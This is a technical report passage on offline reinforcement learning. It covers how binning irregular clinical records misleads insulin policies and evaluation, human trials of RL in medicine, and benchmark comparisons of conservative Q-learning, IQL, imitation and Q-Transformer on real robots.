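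Learning from the original timings requires a small change to the Bellman update, because some decisions last longer than others:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the number of ten-minute steps until the next decision, and $r$ is the discounted reward collected in the meantime. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hour away is multiplied by 0.94 whether the policy makes one decision in that hour or six. IQL's target changes in the same way.

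The policies then treated the test patients for up to 48 simulated hours. The reward favoured glucose between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L. If glucose fell below 0.6 or rose above 33.3 mmol/L, the policy received a large penalty and the run ended.

With the original timings, CQL and IQL clearly outperformed the policy that had produced the data. With four-hour blocks, all three methods did worse than that policy, and up to 60% worse than models trained on the original timings. The results for two-hour blocks were in between. The ten-minute version was the only resampled dataset that led to any improvement over the original policy, with IQL doing modestly better. Behaviour cloning did worst on safety. When it learned from blocks, nearly every run ended early because glucose had become extremely low or high.

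Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) did not detect the failure. For policies trained on blocks, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. A researcher with only the binned records would have seen a large predicted improvement over the clinician and might have proposed a trial. For CQL and IQL on the original timings, FQE's predictions were reasonably accurate.

That accuracy may not carry over to hospitals. The simulated clinician based its decisions on the same information the learner received, so the data had no confounding by severity, a problem that correct timing would not remove.

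### Why pessimism did not help

CQL and IQL protect against choosing actions that are absent from the records, but the reversed rows are in the records, possibly in large numbers. A penalty for rare actions does not correct this error, just as it does not correct confounding by severity.

CQL also keeps the policy close to the apparent behaviour policy in the data, which in the example raises insulin while glucose is normal. The real nurse did not do this. IQL uses only recorded actions, but these include the artificial rate of 3.65 units per hour. FQE learns from the same rows, so it has the same error.

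Reversed records are probably not the only cause of the poor results. The ten-minute dataset kept events in order and averaged no values, yet policies trained on it still did worse than those trained on the original timings. This dataset splits a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions, and the policy can make an error in each. Policies trained on it also learn that they can correct a dose after ten minutes, but in the irregular test they might have to wait two hours.

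The policies trained on blocks had a similar mismatch. They learned from two- or four-hour averages but were tested on current readings, with decisions either every ten minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours. Frost and colleagues did not test the four-hour policies at four-hour intervals, so we cannot tell from their trial how much of the harm came from reversed records and how much from the changed schedule. A hospital that used such a policy at irregular intervals would face both problems, however.

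The random intervals are another limitation, because real clinicians check unstable patients more often. The state included only glucose, insulin rate, time of day and recent carbohydrates, and Frost and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may do more damage here than in a record with many measurements. The four-hour blocks were also long for these data, since decisions came every 65 minutes on average and each block merged between three and four of them. Averaging may do less damage where doctors change doses less often.

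### Shorter steps for sepsis

Four-hour steps have been standard in sepsis research since the AI Clinician. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Policies trained on one- or two-hour steps did best overall when a fixed model estimated the doctors' choices. On two-hour test data, the four policies scored 93.48, 95.16, 91.35 and 91.80, in order of step length. Only the two-hour policy scored above the clinicians' 94.09, and its 95% interval included their score. On four-hour test data, the four policies were within 0.6 points of each other. When a neural network learned the doctors' choices alongside the policy, shorter steps had no consistent advantage.

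These scores are weak evidence about the best step length because they all come from binned records. Binning inflated FQE's predictions for insulin, and this comparison cannot show whether it did the same for sepsis.

Sun and Tang also pair each dose with measurements from the previous block. If blood pressure falls at 10:40 and a doctor starts a vasopressor at 10:54, the data can show the drug before the low pressure. This could make vasopressors look harmful even without confounding by severity. Frost and colleagues counted reversals only for insulin, so their 70% figure does not apply directly to sepsis.

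### Fifty studies, three human trials

Frost and colleagues also reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. In 43 of them, researchers resampled the data. Only one, on the blood thinner warfarin, explicitly modelled irregular decision times. Forty-five studies relied on retrospective evaluation alone, two used simulators, and three ran prospective trials on people. About a dozen of the 50 used an explicitly pessimistic method such as CQL or batch-constrained Q-learning, including both simulator studies but none of the human trials. The review leaves out some studies, such as the Singapore diabetes study.

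One of the human trials, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), adjusted insulin for hospital patients. Another, *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023), controlled electrical stimulation of the brain for Parkinson's disease. The most recent, *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used an app to plan bladder and muscle training after prostate surgery.

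| Trial | Algorithm | Pessimism | Patients | Supervision | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Policy trained in a learned patient model | No value penalty, but an imitation term | 16 inpatients, up to 5 days | A physician confirmed doses twice a day | Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| Gao and colleagues | Deterministic actor-critic (DDPG) | None | 4 patients, monthly visits | Clinical experts closely supervised the trials | 20–55% less stimulation energy, mostly similar symptom control |
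| Fan and colleagues | Q-learning | No value penalty, but preset limits on actions | 16 men, 3 months | Clinicians reviewed uncertain or complex cases | Median leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day |

#### Brain stimulation

Approved devices for Parkinson's disease stimulate the brain at a constant strength, which drains the battery and can impair speech or walking. Gao and colleagues' policy adjusts the strength every two seconds, based on the last 20 seconds of a brain signal that tends to rise when the disease is poorly controlled. The reward is

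$$r=-0.3\,a-[\text{signal above threshold}]$$

where $a$ is the strength as a fraction of the clinician's usual setting, and the bracket is 1 if the signal is too high and 0 otherwise. Looking one step ahead, full stimulation is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of a high signal by more than 30 percentage points.

DDPG failed on offline data in Fujimoto and colleagues' robot simulations. Gao and colleagues mentioned CQL and IQL as alternatives but chose an actor-critic method because these generally learn faster and with less noise. Several features of the trial probably made up for the missing pessimism. The early records came from a controller that picked strengths at random above a safe minimum, so they covered the available actions well. The policy could never exceed the clinician's setting. After each monthly visit, the researchers added the new results to the data and retrained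 the policy, so real outcomes could correct its overestimates.

The energy savings were statistically significant in all four patients. The evidence that symptom control was no worse is weaker, because it rests mostly on finding no significant difference in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes. With so few patients and such short sessions, the trial could have missed a real loss of symptom control.

The trial also compared off-policy estimates with real patients' results in the clinic. For each patient, Gao and colleagues built a model from past sessions and used it to predict the returns of six policies. The model generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling did.

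#### Training after prostate surgery

Fan and colleagues' app suggests small changes, such as 15 more minutes of pelvic floor training. It learned from the records of 150 patients. The reward counted whether patients kept to the programme, with penalties for abrupt changes and for approaching safety limits, but did not directly count urine leaks. An easy programme that patients complete every day could therefore score higher than a harder one that works better.

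The app usually recommends the action with the highest Q-value but occasionally tries another, which is closer to exploration than to pessimism. Preset ranges keep those experiments small. The fall in leaks is hard to attribute to the app because there was no control group and 11 of the 16 men were within three months of surgery, when many patients improve anyway.

#### Insulin in hospital

Wang and colleagues first trained a model of how patients' glucose changes, using data from 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. They then trained the policy inside that model, with a loss that combined the reward with a term that pulled the policy's doses towards the clinicians'. This imitation term was important because the model's glucose predictions were off by more than 2 mmol/L on average, and nothing else discouraged the policy from relying on wrong predictions.

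Their data were also binned, into seven periods a day based on meals and bedtime. This probably did less damage than fixed four-hour blocks would have, because insulin injections tend to follow the same daily routine. The reward gave every glucose reading below 3.9 the same score of −1, so a slightly low reading counted as much as a life-threatening one.

Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Patients spent 61.4% of their time in the target range on the first day and 85.5% on the last, while time below the range barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but with so few patients, the true risk could still be as high as 17%.

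The trial had no control group, so it cannot show that the program did better than doctors alone. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that clinicians adjusting insulin would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting point of 11. In the trial, average glucose fell by the same amount, from 11.1 to 8.6.

An overlapping team has since published a randomised trial of an insulin program, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The trial assigned 149 patients at three hospitals in China either to the program, with physicians reviewing its advice, or to senior physicians. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the program and 73.6% with the physicians. The 95% interval for the difference was −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, and its lower end was above −6, the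 preset limit for judging the program no worse than the physicians. Physicians accepted 752 of the program's 760 recommendations. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia.

This is much stronger evidence than the 16-patient trial, but the algorithm may not use reinforcement learning. Ying and colleagues do not describe it that way, and they cite a different 2023 study for its development. A systematic review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, describes the program only as "machine learning-driven".

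## Three-fingered robots: a hardware test where conservative Q-learning did badly

Hardly any of the medical policies were used on patients, so their developers had to estimate from old records how well they would do. Robotics researchers can run a policy hundreds of times and count its successes, because the worst result of a failed attempt is usually a dropped object. Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) tested five methods this way in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) came last, and behaviour cloning matched or beat it on every dataset from the real robots.

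### The robot and its recordings

The TriFinger robot has three fingers, each with three motorised joints, around a bowl-shaped arena that holds a cube. A policy sets the torque of all nine motors fifty times a second, based on the state of the fingers and the estimated position of the cube. Success is judged only at the end of each attempt. In the push task, the cube must then be within 2 cm of a target on the floor. In the lift task, the robot must then be holding the cube near a target in the air, within 22 degrees of the right orientation.

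Gürtler and colleagues trained expert policies by trial and error in a simulator and ran them on six real robots. The "expert" datasets contain only these runs. A second type takes half its runs from the expert and half from a weaker policy with random noise in its actions. The "mixed" datasets contain runs from policies saved at many stages of training. Each dataset holds 16 hours of pushing (3,840 attempts) or 20 hours of lifting (2,400 attempts). Software chose every action from measurements of the kind stored in the data, so unrecorded reasons for actions don't distort these datasets as they do medical records.

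Two of the five methods have not appeared earlier in this report. Critic-regularised regression (CRR) imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those to which a learned value network assigns high values. Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) improves the policy while constraining it to stay close to the behaviour policy. The researchers trained each method five times on each dataset and tested every resulting policy in 48 pushes or 36 lifts on real robots.

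| Dataset | Success in the recordings | Behaviour cloning | CRR | AWAC | Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, expert | 92% | 74% | 87% | 80% | 75% | 54% |
| Push, half expert and half weak | 51% | 48% | 84% | 69% | 68% | 14% |
| Push, mixed | 49% | 29% | 30% | 61% | 66% | 2% |
| Lift, expert | 66% | 27% | 57% | 24% | 29% | 0% |
| Lift, half expert and half weak | 40% | 2% | 17% | 3% | 11% | 0% |
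| Lift, mixed | 42% | 0% | 18% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

On the mixed pushing data, IQL succeeded more than twice as often as imitation and did better than the policies in the recordings. Learning from rewards can therefore help when the recordings vary in quality, even with IQL's form of pessimism, and the failure was specific to CQL.

Lifting was hard for every method, and poor examples made results worse. CRR succeeded in 38% of lifts when it trained on only the expert half of the mixed dataset, and in 17% when it also trained on the weak half.

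### Looking for the cause

The researchers tuned CQL more than the other methods. It learned nothing with its default settings, so they tried 405 combinations on simulated expert pushes and another 48 on simulated lifts. In both searches they chose a penalty weight of 20, which was the highest value in the lift search. Weaker penalties evidently did no better, so too much pessimism is unlikely to explain CQL's poor results, at least within the range they tried.

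The lack of a simulator for tuning can't explain this either, since Gürtler and colleagues had one. With the setting they chose, CQL still succeeded in only 3% of simulated pushes in the final test, even though it trained on the same dataset they had used to choose the setting. That setting may have scored best among 405 noisy results by luck, much like the high dose that cured both of its patients. The researchers note that CQL's developers had reported similar sensitivity on robot data and proposed remedies, but the software library used in the study did not yet include them.

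CQL did much better on real pushes (54%) than on simulated ones. The researchers suggest that real-world randomness made the recorded data more varied, which would point to narrow data as the problem. But CQL's success rate was 2% when trained on the mixed data, which come from 22 different stages of training and must be more varied still. Variety among the policies evidently did not help CQL in the same way.

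Camera images reach the policy 100 to 200 milliseconds late, which is 5 to 10 control steps. The simulator reproduces this delay, and CQL failed there too, so the delay might have contributed to both failures, but the other methods worked despite it. Differences between individual robots explain even less of CQL's poor performance, because on a robot that had supplied no training data, CQL succeeded in 61% of pushes and behaviour cloning in 80%, both slightly better than on the original robots.

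A more promising explanation lies in how CQL turns Q-values into torques. A program choosing among 25 sepsis doses can compare all 25 Q-values. This is impossible with nine continuous torques, so CQL trains a policy network to follow the slope of the Q-values toward higher values. Choi and Xu (2026) point out in *RankQ* that CQL's penalty has no lower bound, so long training can keep lowering the values of unrecorded actions. The slopes then become extremely steep, and the policy receives large, unstable updates. In their toy example with two-dimensional actions, CQL's slopes were several orders of magnitude steeper than those of other methods.

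This explanation fits the TriFinger results. CRR, AWAC and IQL all train the policy by some form of weighted imitation, so even a badly shaped value network mostly changes only which recorded actions they copy, whereas CQL constrains the policy only through the Q-values. TD3+BC follows the slope of the Q-values but also penalises distance from the recorded actions, and a team using it later came second in a competition on the same robots. Nobody has tested the explanation directly on this benchmark. A modified version of CQL's penalty did work in Q-Transformer, a system for robot arms.

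### Tuning without trials

Gürtler and colleagues report results for each method's default settings because a developer without a simulator or spare robot time may have to use them. The gains from tuning in the simulator carried over only partly to the real robots. Tuning raised IQL's success rate on expert lifting data from 47% to 80% in simulation and from 29% to 48% on the real robots. CRR improved slightly in simulation but went from 57% to 54% on the real robots.

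Performance depends on which saved version of a policy is used as well as on the settings, because a policy can get better or worse during training. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) picked policies either by their error on held-out data or by taking the last one saved. The chosen policies succeeded 10% to 100% less often, in relative terms, than the best one from the same training run.

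The competition avoided this difficulty by letting teams run their policies on the real robots and see the scores and videos, although they could train only on the recordings (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023, *Real Robot Challenge 2022*). Teams submitted 1,660 jobs of about four minutes each, or roughly 110 hours of robot time.

### Imitating people, and filtering out the bad examples

The TriFinger recordings came from robots controlled by software, but many robots learn from demonstrations by people who steer them remotely. Mandlekar and colleagues compared CQL, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) and imitation learning on such demonstrations in simulation. They tested policies throughout training and reported the best result, so their figures are more favourable than a developer who can't run such tests could expect.

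Trained on 200 demonstrations by one skilled operator, behaviour cloning placed a can in the right bin in 95% of attempts, BCQ in 89% and CQL in 38%. When the robot had to fit a square nut onto a rod, the rates were 79%, 50% and 5%. Human inconsistency can't fully explain CQL's low success rates, because with can-placing data generated by software, CQL succeeded in only 1% of attempts, compared with 65% for behaviour cloning and 75% for BCQ.

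Behaviour cloning succeeded in 64% of attempts, BCQ in 45% and CQL in 6% on a dataset that should have suited reward-based learning particularly well. For each of 100 starting positions, an operator had recorded one success and one deliberate failure, in which the can landed outside the bin. Reward-based methods can use the rewards to tell the two apart, whereas behaviour cloning imitates both.

The team that won the TriFinger competition adopted the idea of choosing good examples but kept the simpler learner, behavioral cloning. *Identifying Expert Behavior in Offline Training Datasets Improves Behavioral Cloning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) explains how the team picked out the expert runs from the benchmark's "mixed" datasets, which were half expert and half weak.

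They first assumed that the 10% of runs with the highest rewards came from the expert. They then trained a classifier to tell the state-action pairs in those runs from artificial ones with random states or actions. If the classifier rated another run as expert enough, they added it to the training set. They repeated this until the set stopped changing, then trained a policy to imitate the selected runs.

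On the lifting data, plain imitation averaged a total reward of 489, compared with 606 for CRR and 698 for TD3+BC. Imitating the selected runs averaged 917. The team raised this to 1,038 by rotating the data to exploit the robot's three-way symmetry and then fine-tuning on the original data. Imitating just the top 10% of runs averaged 503, probably because it left too little data.

Wang and colleagues did not test CQL, but the competition organisers compared the teams' official scores with the benchmark's results on the same four datasets. On average, the winners scored 784, the policies in the recordings 751, CRR 714, plain imitation 516 and CQL 354.

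The filter relied on a consistent expert having produced half of the data, and the team tuned the filter's threshold based on how the resulting policies performed. The benchmark's own mixed lifting data come from 59 stages of training, so there may be no single expert whose data the filter could pick out.

### Useless policies and damaging ones

The TriFinger results measure success and reward, so they don't show whether CQL damaged the robots more than the other methods did. A policy that never lifts the cube may do no harm, while a more successful one might wear out the motors.

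Gürtler and colleagues took several precautions to prevent damage to the robots. Policies trained in simulation tended to produce rapidly oscillating torques, which increase wear, so the researchers penalised abrupt changes when they trained the experts. Software limited the torques and joint positions. The robots also ran regular self-tests, and if one failed during data collection, the system shut that robot down and emailed the maintainers.

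Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, report direct evidence of strain. They trained policies to insert a peg into a board with a real Franka arm, using 50 successful human demonstrations. One method was calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), which changes CQL's penalty to

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[\max(Q(s,a),V(s))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

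where $V(s)$ is the value of a reference policy. Once an action's Q-value falls below $V(s)$, the first term stops pushing it down. This supplies the floor that CQL lacks.

Imitation inserted the peg in 14 of 20 trials. Cal-QL succeeded in 2 when it always took its preferred action and 4 when it sampled actions from its policy. The sampling version also made jerky movements that were absent from the demonstrations, which caused four safety violations.

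Conservative Q-learning, which is designed to avoid unfamiliar actions, had therefore chosen unfamiliar actions that were unsafe for the hardware. Dodeja and colleagues attribute the poor results to the data. A value network can learn little from a small set of successful demonstrations, because the set contains no failures for comparison.

### When the robot does not carry out the chosen action

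A worn motor may deliver less torque than the policy asks for. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, tested such faults on three simulated legged robots. They trained policies with TD3+BC on expert recordings, then changed the command to each joint $i$ during testing:

$$\tilde a_i=(1+\delta_i)\,a_i,\qquad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

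The errors $\delta_i$ stayed fixed throughout an attempt. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.3 for the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah, and 0.5 for the four-legged Ant. One test used random errors, and another used a search algorithm to look for the most harmful combination. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and a score of 100 matches an expert.

| Robot | No errors | Random errors | Harmful errors | Harmful errors, after practice with them |
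|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111.1 | 62.9 | 13.7 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6 | 75.0 | 12.1 | 55.3 |
| Ant | 119.9 | 86.6 | −21.0 | 91.6 |

Random errors are probably closer to ordinary wear, and they reduced the policies' scores by 22% to 43%. Ayabe and colleagues argue that conservative training is incompatible with robustness to such faults. A policy may have to command more torque than the recordings contain to compensate for a weak motor, and the penalty discourages this.

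The paper's control experiment suggests that pessimism is only part of the problem. The policies practised in the simulator with neither the penalty nor any motor errors, and were then tested with harmful errors. Hopper scored 16.7, HalfCheetah 41.0 and Ant 32.9. Two of the three robots improved considerably, but all three did better after practising with the errors. No offline method can learn to control a weak motor from recordings of healthy ones. The practice also lowered Hopper's score in tests without errors, from 111.1 to 84.3.

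### Newer comparisons

Later results broadly agree with the TriFinger ranking. In soft-robot control, *DiSA-IQL* (2025) reports success rates of 99.2% for behaviour cloning, 93.3% for IQL and 65.8% for CQL. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) finds that IQL and imitation do about equally well on expert data, but IQL does better when most of the data is poor. The peg-insertion trials extend the comparison to a different real arm and human demonstrations, but they used Cal-QL instead of plain CQL.

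Robotics researchers increasingly use recordings as a starting point and then let the robot practise. Dodeja and colleagues estimated Q-values from their imitation policy and some of its attempts. During practice, the robot compared the imitation policy's action with that of a new policy still in training and took the one with the higher estimated value. It reached 20 successes in 20 peg insertions without a safety violation.

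Choi and Xu replaced CQL's rule of favouring all recorded actions with a ranking, in which actions from successful attempts should have higher values than slightly altered versions of them, which should in turn have higher values than random actions. They started with a pretrained model that controls a robot from images and instructions, trained it on 800 of its own attempts, and then let it practise in simulation. Its success rate at stacking cubes with a real robot rose from 43.1% to 88.9%.

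Both results depend on practice, so they don't show that a better penalty would make purely offline learning reliable.

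## Robot arms trained on fleet and deployment logs

The TriFinger datasets held 16 to 20 hours of recordings of a single task, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) did badly on them. Laboratories with fleets of robots have collected far more data. Google researchers trained a grasping policy on 580,000 recorded attempts, which seven robot arms collected over about 800 robot-hours. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) reports that this policy succeeded in 87% of attempts on unfamiliar objects when it learned from the recordings alone, and in 96% after about 28,000 further grasps during training.

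### What the extra grasps were worth

At each step, the QT-Opt policy receives a camera image, the gripper's height and whether the gripper is open. It chooses how to move and turn the gripper, whether to open or close it, and whether to stop. The reward is 1 if the robot ends up holding an object, minus 0.05 for each step. The program searches for a good action by scoring 64 random candidates with its Q-network, then 64 more that resemble the best six. This search approximates the maximum in Q-learning, so it can select actions whose values the network overestimates.

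QT-Opt introduces pessimism mainly by keeping two older copies of its single Q-network and using the lower of their estimates in the training target. This raised the success rate of an earlier version of the offline policy from 63% to 81%. A similar precaution did not stop runaway overestimation in Kumar and colleagues' Hopper test. QT-Opt probably avoided this partly because its loss function is designed for values between 0 and 1, which limits how far its estimates can rise.

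The recordings were also varied. The first ones came from a simple script, and later ones came from earlier versions of the QT-Opt policy, which took a random action 20% of the time. In simulation, policies trained on 300,000 steps succeeded 20% of the time when the data came from the script alone, 37% when it came from a half-trained policy, and 86% when half came from each. The 87% on real robots is an offline result only in a limited sense, because earlier versions of the policy had collected some of the data.

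Even so, the final practice helped a lot. Expanding the recordings from 320,000 to 580,000 grasps had raised success from 78% to 87%. The 28,000 practice grasps then raised it to 96%, the same gain from about a ninth as much new data. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that practice let the policy correct "erroneous and over-optimistic extrapolations", a correction that adding more old recordings cannot guarantee.

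Pessimism about values did not protect the robot from collisions. The researchers set hard limits on where the gripper could go, which made some objects in the corners of the bin impossible to grasp.

### Q-Transformer's update, worked by hand

*Q-Transformer* (Chebotar, Vuong and colleagues, 2023) applied offline learning to a much wider range of tasks at Google DeepMind. Its policy follows written instructions and controls eight quantities at once: three for position, three for orientation, one for the gripper and one for ending the attempt. Each quantity has 256 settings, or bins, so comparing every combination would require $256^8$ Q-values, about 18 billion billion.

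Q-Transformer instead chooses the eight settings one after another, so it compares only 8 × 256 = 2,048 values. Each choice depends on those already made for the same movement. For a partial action $a_{1:i}$, the training target is

$$
\text{target}=\begin{cases}\max_{a_{i+1}}Q(s,a_{1:i},a_{i+1}) & \text{if } i<8\\[4pt] r+\gamma\max_{a'_1}Q(s',a'_1) & \text{if } i=8\end{cases}
$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.98 and applies only when the robot moves to the next time step. The reward is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. The network's outputs always lie between 0 and 1, so one can read a Q-value as the chance of success, reduced slightly for each time step the attempt takes.

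Suppose an arm is reaching for a can and each of its actions has only two parts, a direction (left, straight or right) and a gripper command (open, half-closed or closed). In the recording, the arm goes straight and closes the gripper, and the reward arrives five steps later.

The update for "closed" uses the best value at the next time step. If that value is 0.90, the target is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882. Q-Transformer also computes the discounted return from the rest of the recorded attempt, $0.98^5 = 0.904$, and uses the larger number. Chebotar and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the best policy must do at least as well as the recorded one. That is true on average, but a single lucky success can set the target too high.

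The update for "straight" uses the highest value among the gripper commands that could follow it. Suppose the network currently assigns 0.20 to open, 0.95 to half-closed and 0.80 to closed. The target for "straight" is then 0.95, the value of half-closed, a command that nobody tried.

The penalty is meant to remove such errors. For each part of a recorded action, the network minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q_{\text{recorded}}-\text{target}\big)^2+\frac{\alpha}{2(N-1)}\sum_{\text{other bins}}Q^2$$

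where $N$ is the number of bins and $\alpha$ is 1. The second term pulls every unrecorded bin towards 0, the lowest return an attempt can have. One training step of size 0.5 changes the three gripper values as follows:

| Gripper command | Value before | Pulled towards | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Half-closed | 0.95 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Closed (recorded) | 0.80 | 0.904 | 0.85 |

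"Closed" now has the highest value. At the next update, the target for "straight" falls from 0.95 to 0.904, because the recorded return is still higher than 0.85.

### A penalty with a floor

Chebotar and colleagues changed the penalty because CQL's standard version has no floor and can push values below anything the robot could actually earn.

The difference is easiest to see in a table of Q-values that can take any number. If $\beta$ is the share of recordings that use a bin, the Q-Transformer penalty leads to

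$$Q_{\text{new}}=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\alpha(1-\beta)/(N-1)}\times\text{target}$$

Here are the results for three bins with a target of 0.90, next to CQL's tabular solution from the first section. Both use $\alpha = 1$, and the CQL values hold if its penalty samples all 256 bins equally.

| Share of recordings using the bin | Q-Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 0.65 | 1.51 |
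| 0.1% | 0.18 | −2.01 |

CQL gives impossible values in all three rows, above 1 for the more common bins and below 0 for the rarest. A smaller $\alpha$ would reduce the errors but would not set a lower bound on the values. Q-Transformer multiplies the target by a number between 0 and 1, so its values stay in the possible range.

Repeated multiplication could still make the values too low. At a share of 50%, one update removes only 0.4% of the value, but an average attempt has 35 steps with eight updates each. If values passed through all 280 updates, they would shrink by two thirds even before discounting. Using the recorded return as a minimum target prevents this for successful attempts. This may partly explain why performance collapsed when the researchers removed the recorded returns, although they attribute the benefit of these returns to faster learning.

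Chebotar and colleagues also tested other penalties in a simulated picking task. About 8% of the recordings were human demonstrations, and the rest were noisy replays of them. With CQL's standard penalty, success dropped to around 8%. Without any penalty, performance collapsed. They suspect that CQL's penalty made the policy copy the mixture of good and bad behaviour in the data, because the penalty raises the value of every recorded action, including those that led to failure.

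QT-Opt combined with CQL was among the better methods in the same simulated task, so this result does not show that CQL fails in general. But the standard CQL penalty failed in Q-Transformer, which compares bins directly and never follows a slope. This suggests that steep Q-value slopes, which may have hurt CQL on the TriFinger robots, are not its only problem.

### Seventy-two tasks on real robots

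For the main experiment, Chebotar and colleagues used data from 13 robots. People steered the robots through about 38,000 successful demonstrations covering more than 700 tasks, with at most 100 per task. The data also included about 20,000 failed attempts that the robots recorded while running imitation policies. The researchers removed the successful attempts from those runs, so Q-Transformer had no more successes to learn from than imitation learning did.

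They compared it with implicit Q-learning (IQL), plain imitation of the demonstrations, and a Decision Transformer, which imitates actions conditioned on a target reward.

| Task type | Tasks | Q-Transformer | Decision Transformer | IQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place with a drawer | 18 | 64% | 49% | 11% | 17% |
| Open or close a drawer | 7 | 33% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Move one object near another | 47 | 71% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
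| Reported average | | 56% | 33% | 27% | 25% |
| Average weighted by number of tasks | 72 | 66% | 39% | 43% | 42% |

The paper describes the reported figures as averages over 72 tasks, but they match an unweighted average of the scores for the three task types. That gives the seven drawer tasks as much total weight as the 47 object-moving tasks. If every task counts equally, Q-Transformer stays well ahead, but the Decision Transformer drops from second place to last.

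Q-Transformer's advantage over imitation shrank with more demonstrations. When the dataset contained about 115,000 successful and 185,000 failed attempts, Q-Transformer succeeded 88% of the time, imitation 82% and the Decision Transformer 78%. The researchers trained each model only once on this dataset, so the six-point lead is modest evidence that Q-Transformer is better than imitation. Failed attempts seem to help most when good examples are scarce.

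### Improving general robot models from their own logs

Many newer systems start with a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers train it to imitate demonstrations, then run it on robots, record what happens, and use the recordings to improve it. They often repeat this several times, training offline between rounds, so the training algorithm still has to estimate how good each action is from a fixed set of recordings.

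*ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicitly pessimistic critic, the network that estimates the value of actions. By default, the critic makes two estimates for each short sequence of actions and uses the lower one. If the estimates for an unfamiliar movement are 0.9 and 0.4, it uses 0.4. The policy then learns to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those the critic scores higher. It is therefore never directly trained to take an overestimated action that is missing from the recordings.

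They use pessimism because they found that ordinary methods overestimate the value of actions for which there is little data. They add that having to avoid dangerous movements makes this worse, because the robot then collects less varied data.

*ALOE* had the highest final success rate on all four real tasks: packing a phone, assembling a phone, folding laundry and sorting objects. On laundry, it succeeded in 58.7% of 60 trials. A version that estimated the value of each situation without considering actions reached 50.3%, and one that replaced ALOE's value updates with average recorded returns reached 45.0%. Each figure has a margin of about six percentage points, so the laundry results alone do not clearly separate the three versions. For sorting unfamiliar objects, using the lowest value estimate worked better than using the average.

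Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, build on IQL instead. Their value estimate comes from a high quantile of the values of recorded actions, which preserves rare successes that an average would hide. The policy aims for

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

The old policy's probability of choosing an action limits how much a false value can raise that probability in the new policy. Suppose the old policy chooses a grasp with a value of 0.5 90% of the time and one with a value of 0.9 the other 10%. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the probability of the better grasp rises to about 45%. A movement with an old probability of 0.01% and a false value of 1.0 would rise only to about 0.07%.

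Wang and colleagues used this method on 16 two-armed robots. A single policy averaged a 95% success rate across eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea, cocktails and juice. The drinks took three to five minutes each. The final policy had learned from practice and human interventions as well as from old data, so the 95% is not an offline result. RL-100, another system with real-robot results, also uses IQL and combines rounds of offline training with practice.

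Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, takes a simpler approach in RECAP. RECAP trains a critic to estimate how well recorded attempts usually turn out from a given situation, then labels each recorded action by its advantage, which is how much better or worse things went than expected. The model learns to imitate the actions with these labels as input, and at run time it receives the label for a good action. RECAP never uses a Q-network to evaluate unrecorded actions. Yang and colleagues object that the critic's values reflect how well the mix of people and older policies that produced the data performed, which may be a poor guide to what the current policy can do. *ALOE* outperformed their version of RECAP on phone assembly.

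### Optimism about recorded outcomes

*ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, also labels actions by advantage but estimates values optimistically. The paper argues that the average outcome is too low an estimate when the recordings contain many clumsy attempts. For example, a robot may have failed four times from a difficult position and recovered once, which shows that recovery is possible.

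*ROVE* uses the lopsided average from IQL, which gives more weight to better outcomes. It applies this average only to recorded behaviour, so it can favour good outcomes without favouring unfamiliar actions. IQL also takes an ordinary average over the results of each action, which protects against lucky outcomes. *ROVE* omits this step and applies the lopsided average directly to situations, so it can overvalue those where success came from luck. If the same action succeeds one time in five by chance, its true value is 0.2, but the lopsided average at $\tau = 0.7$ is 0.37.

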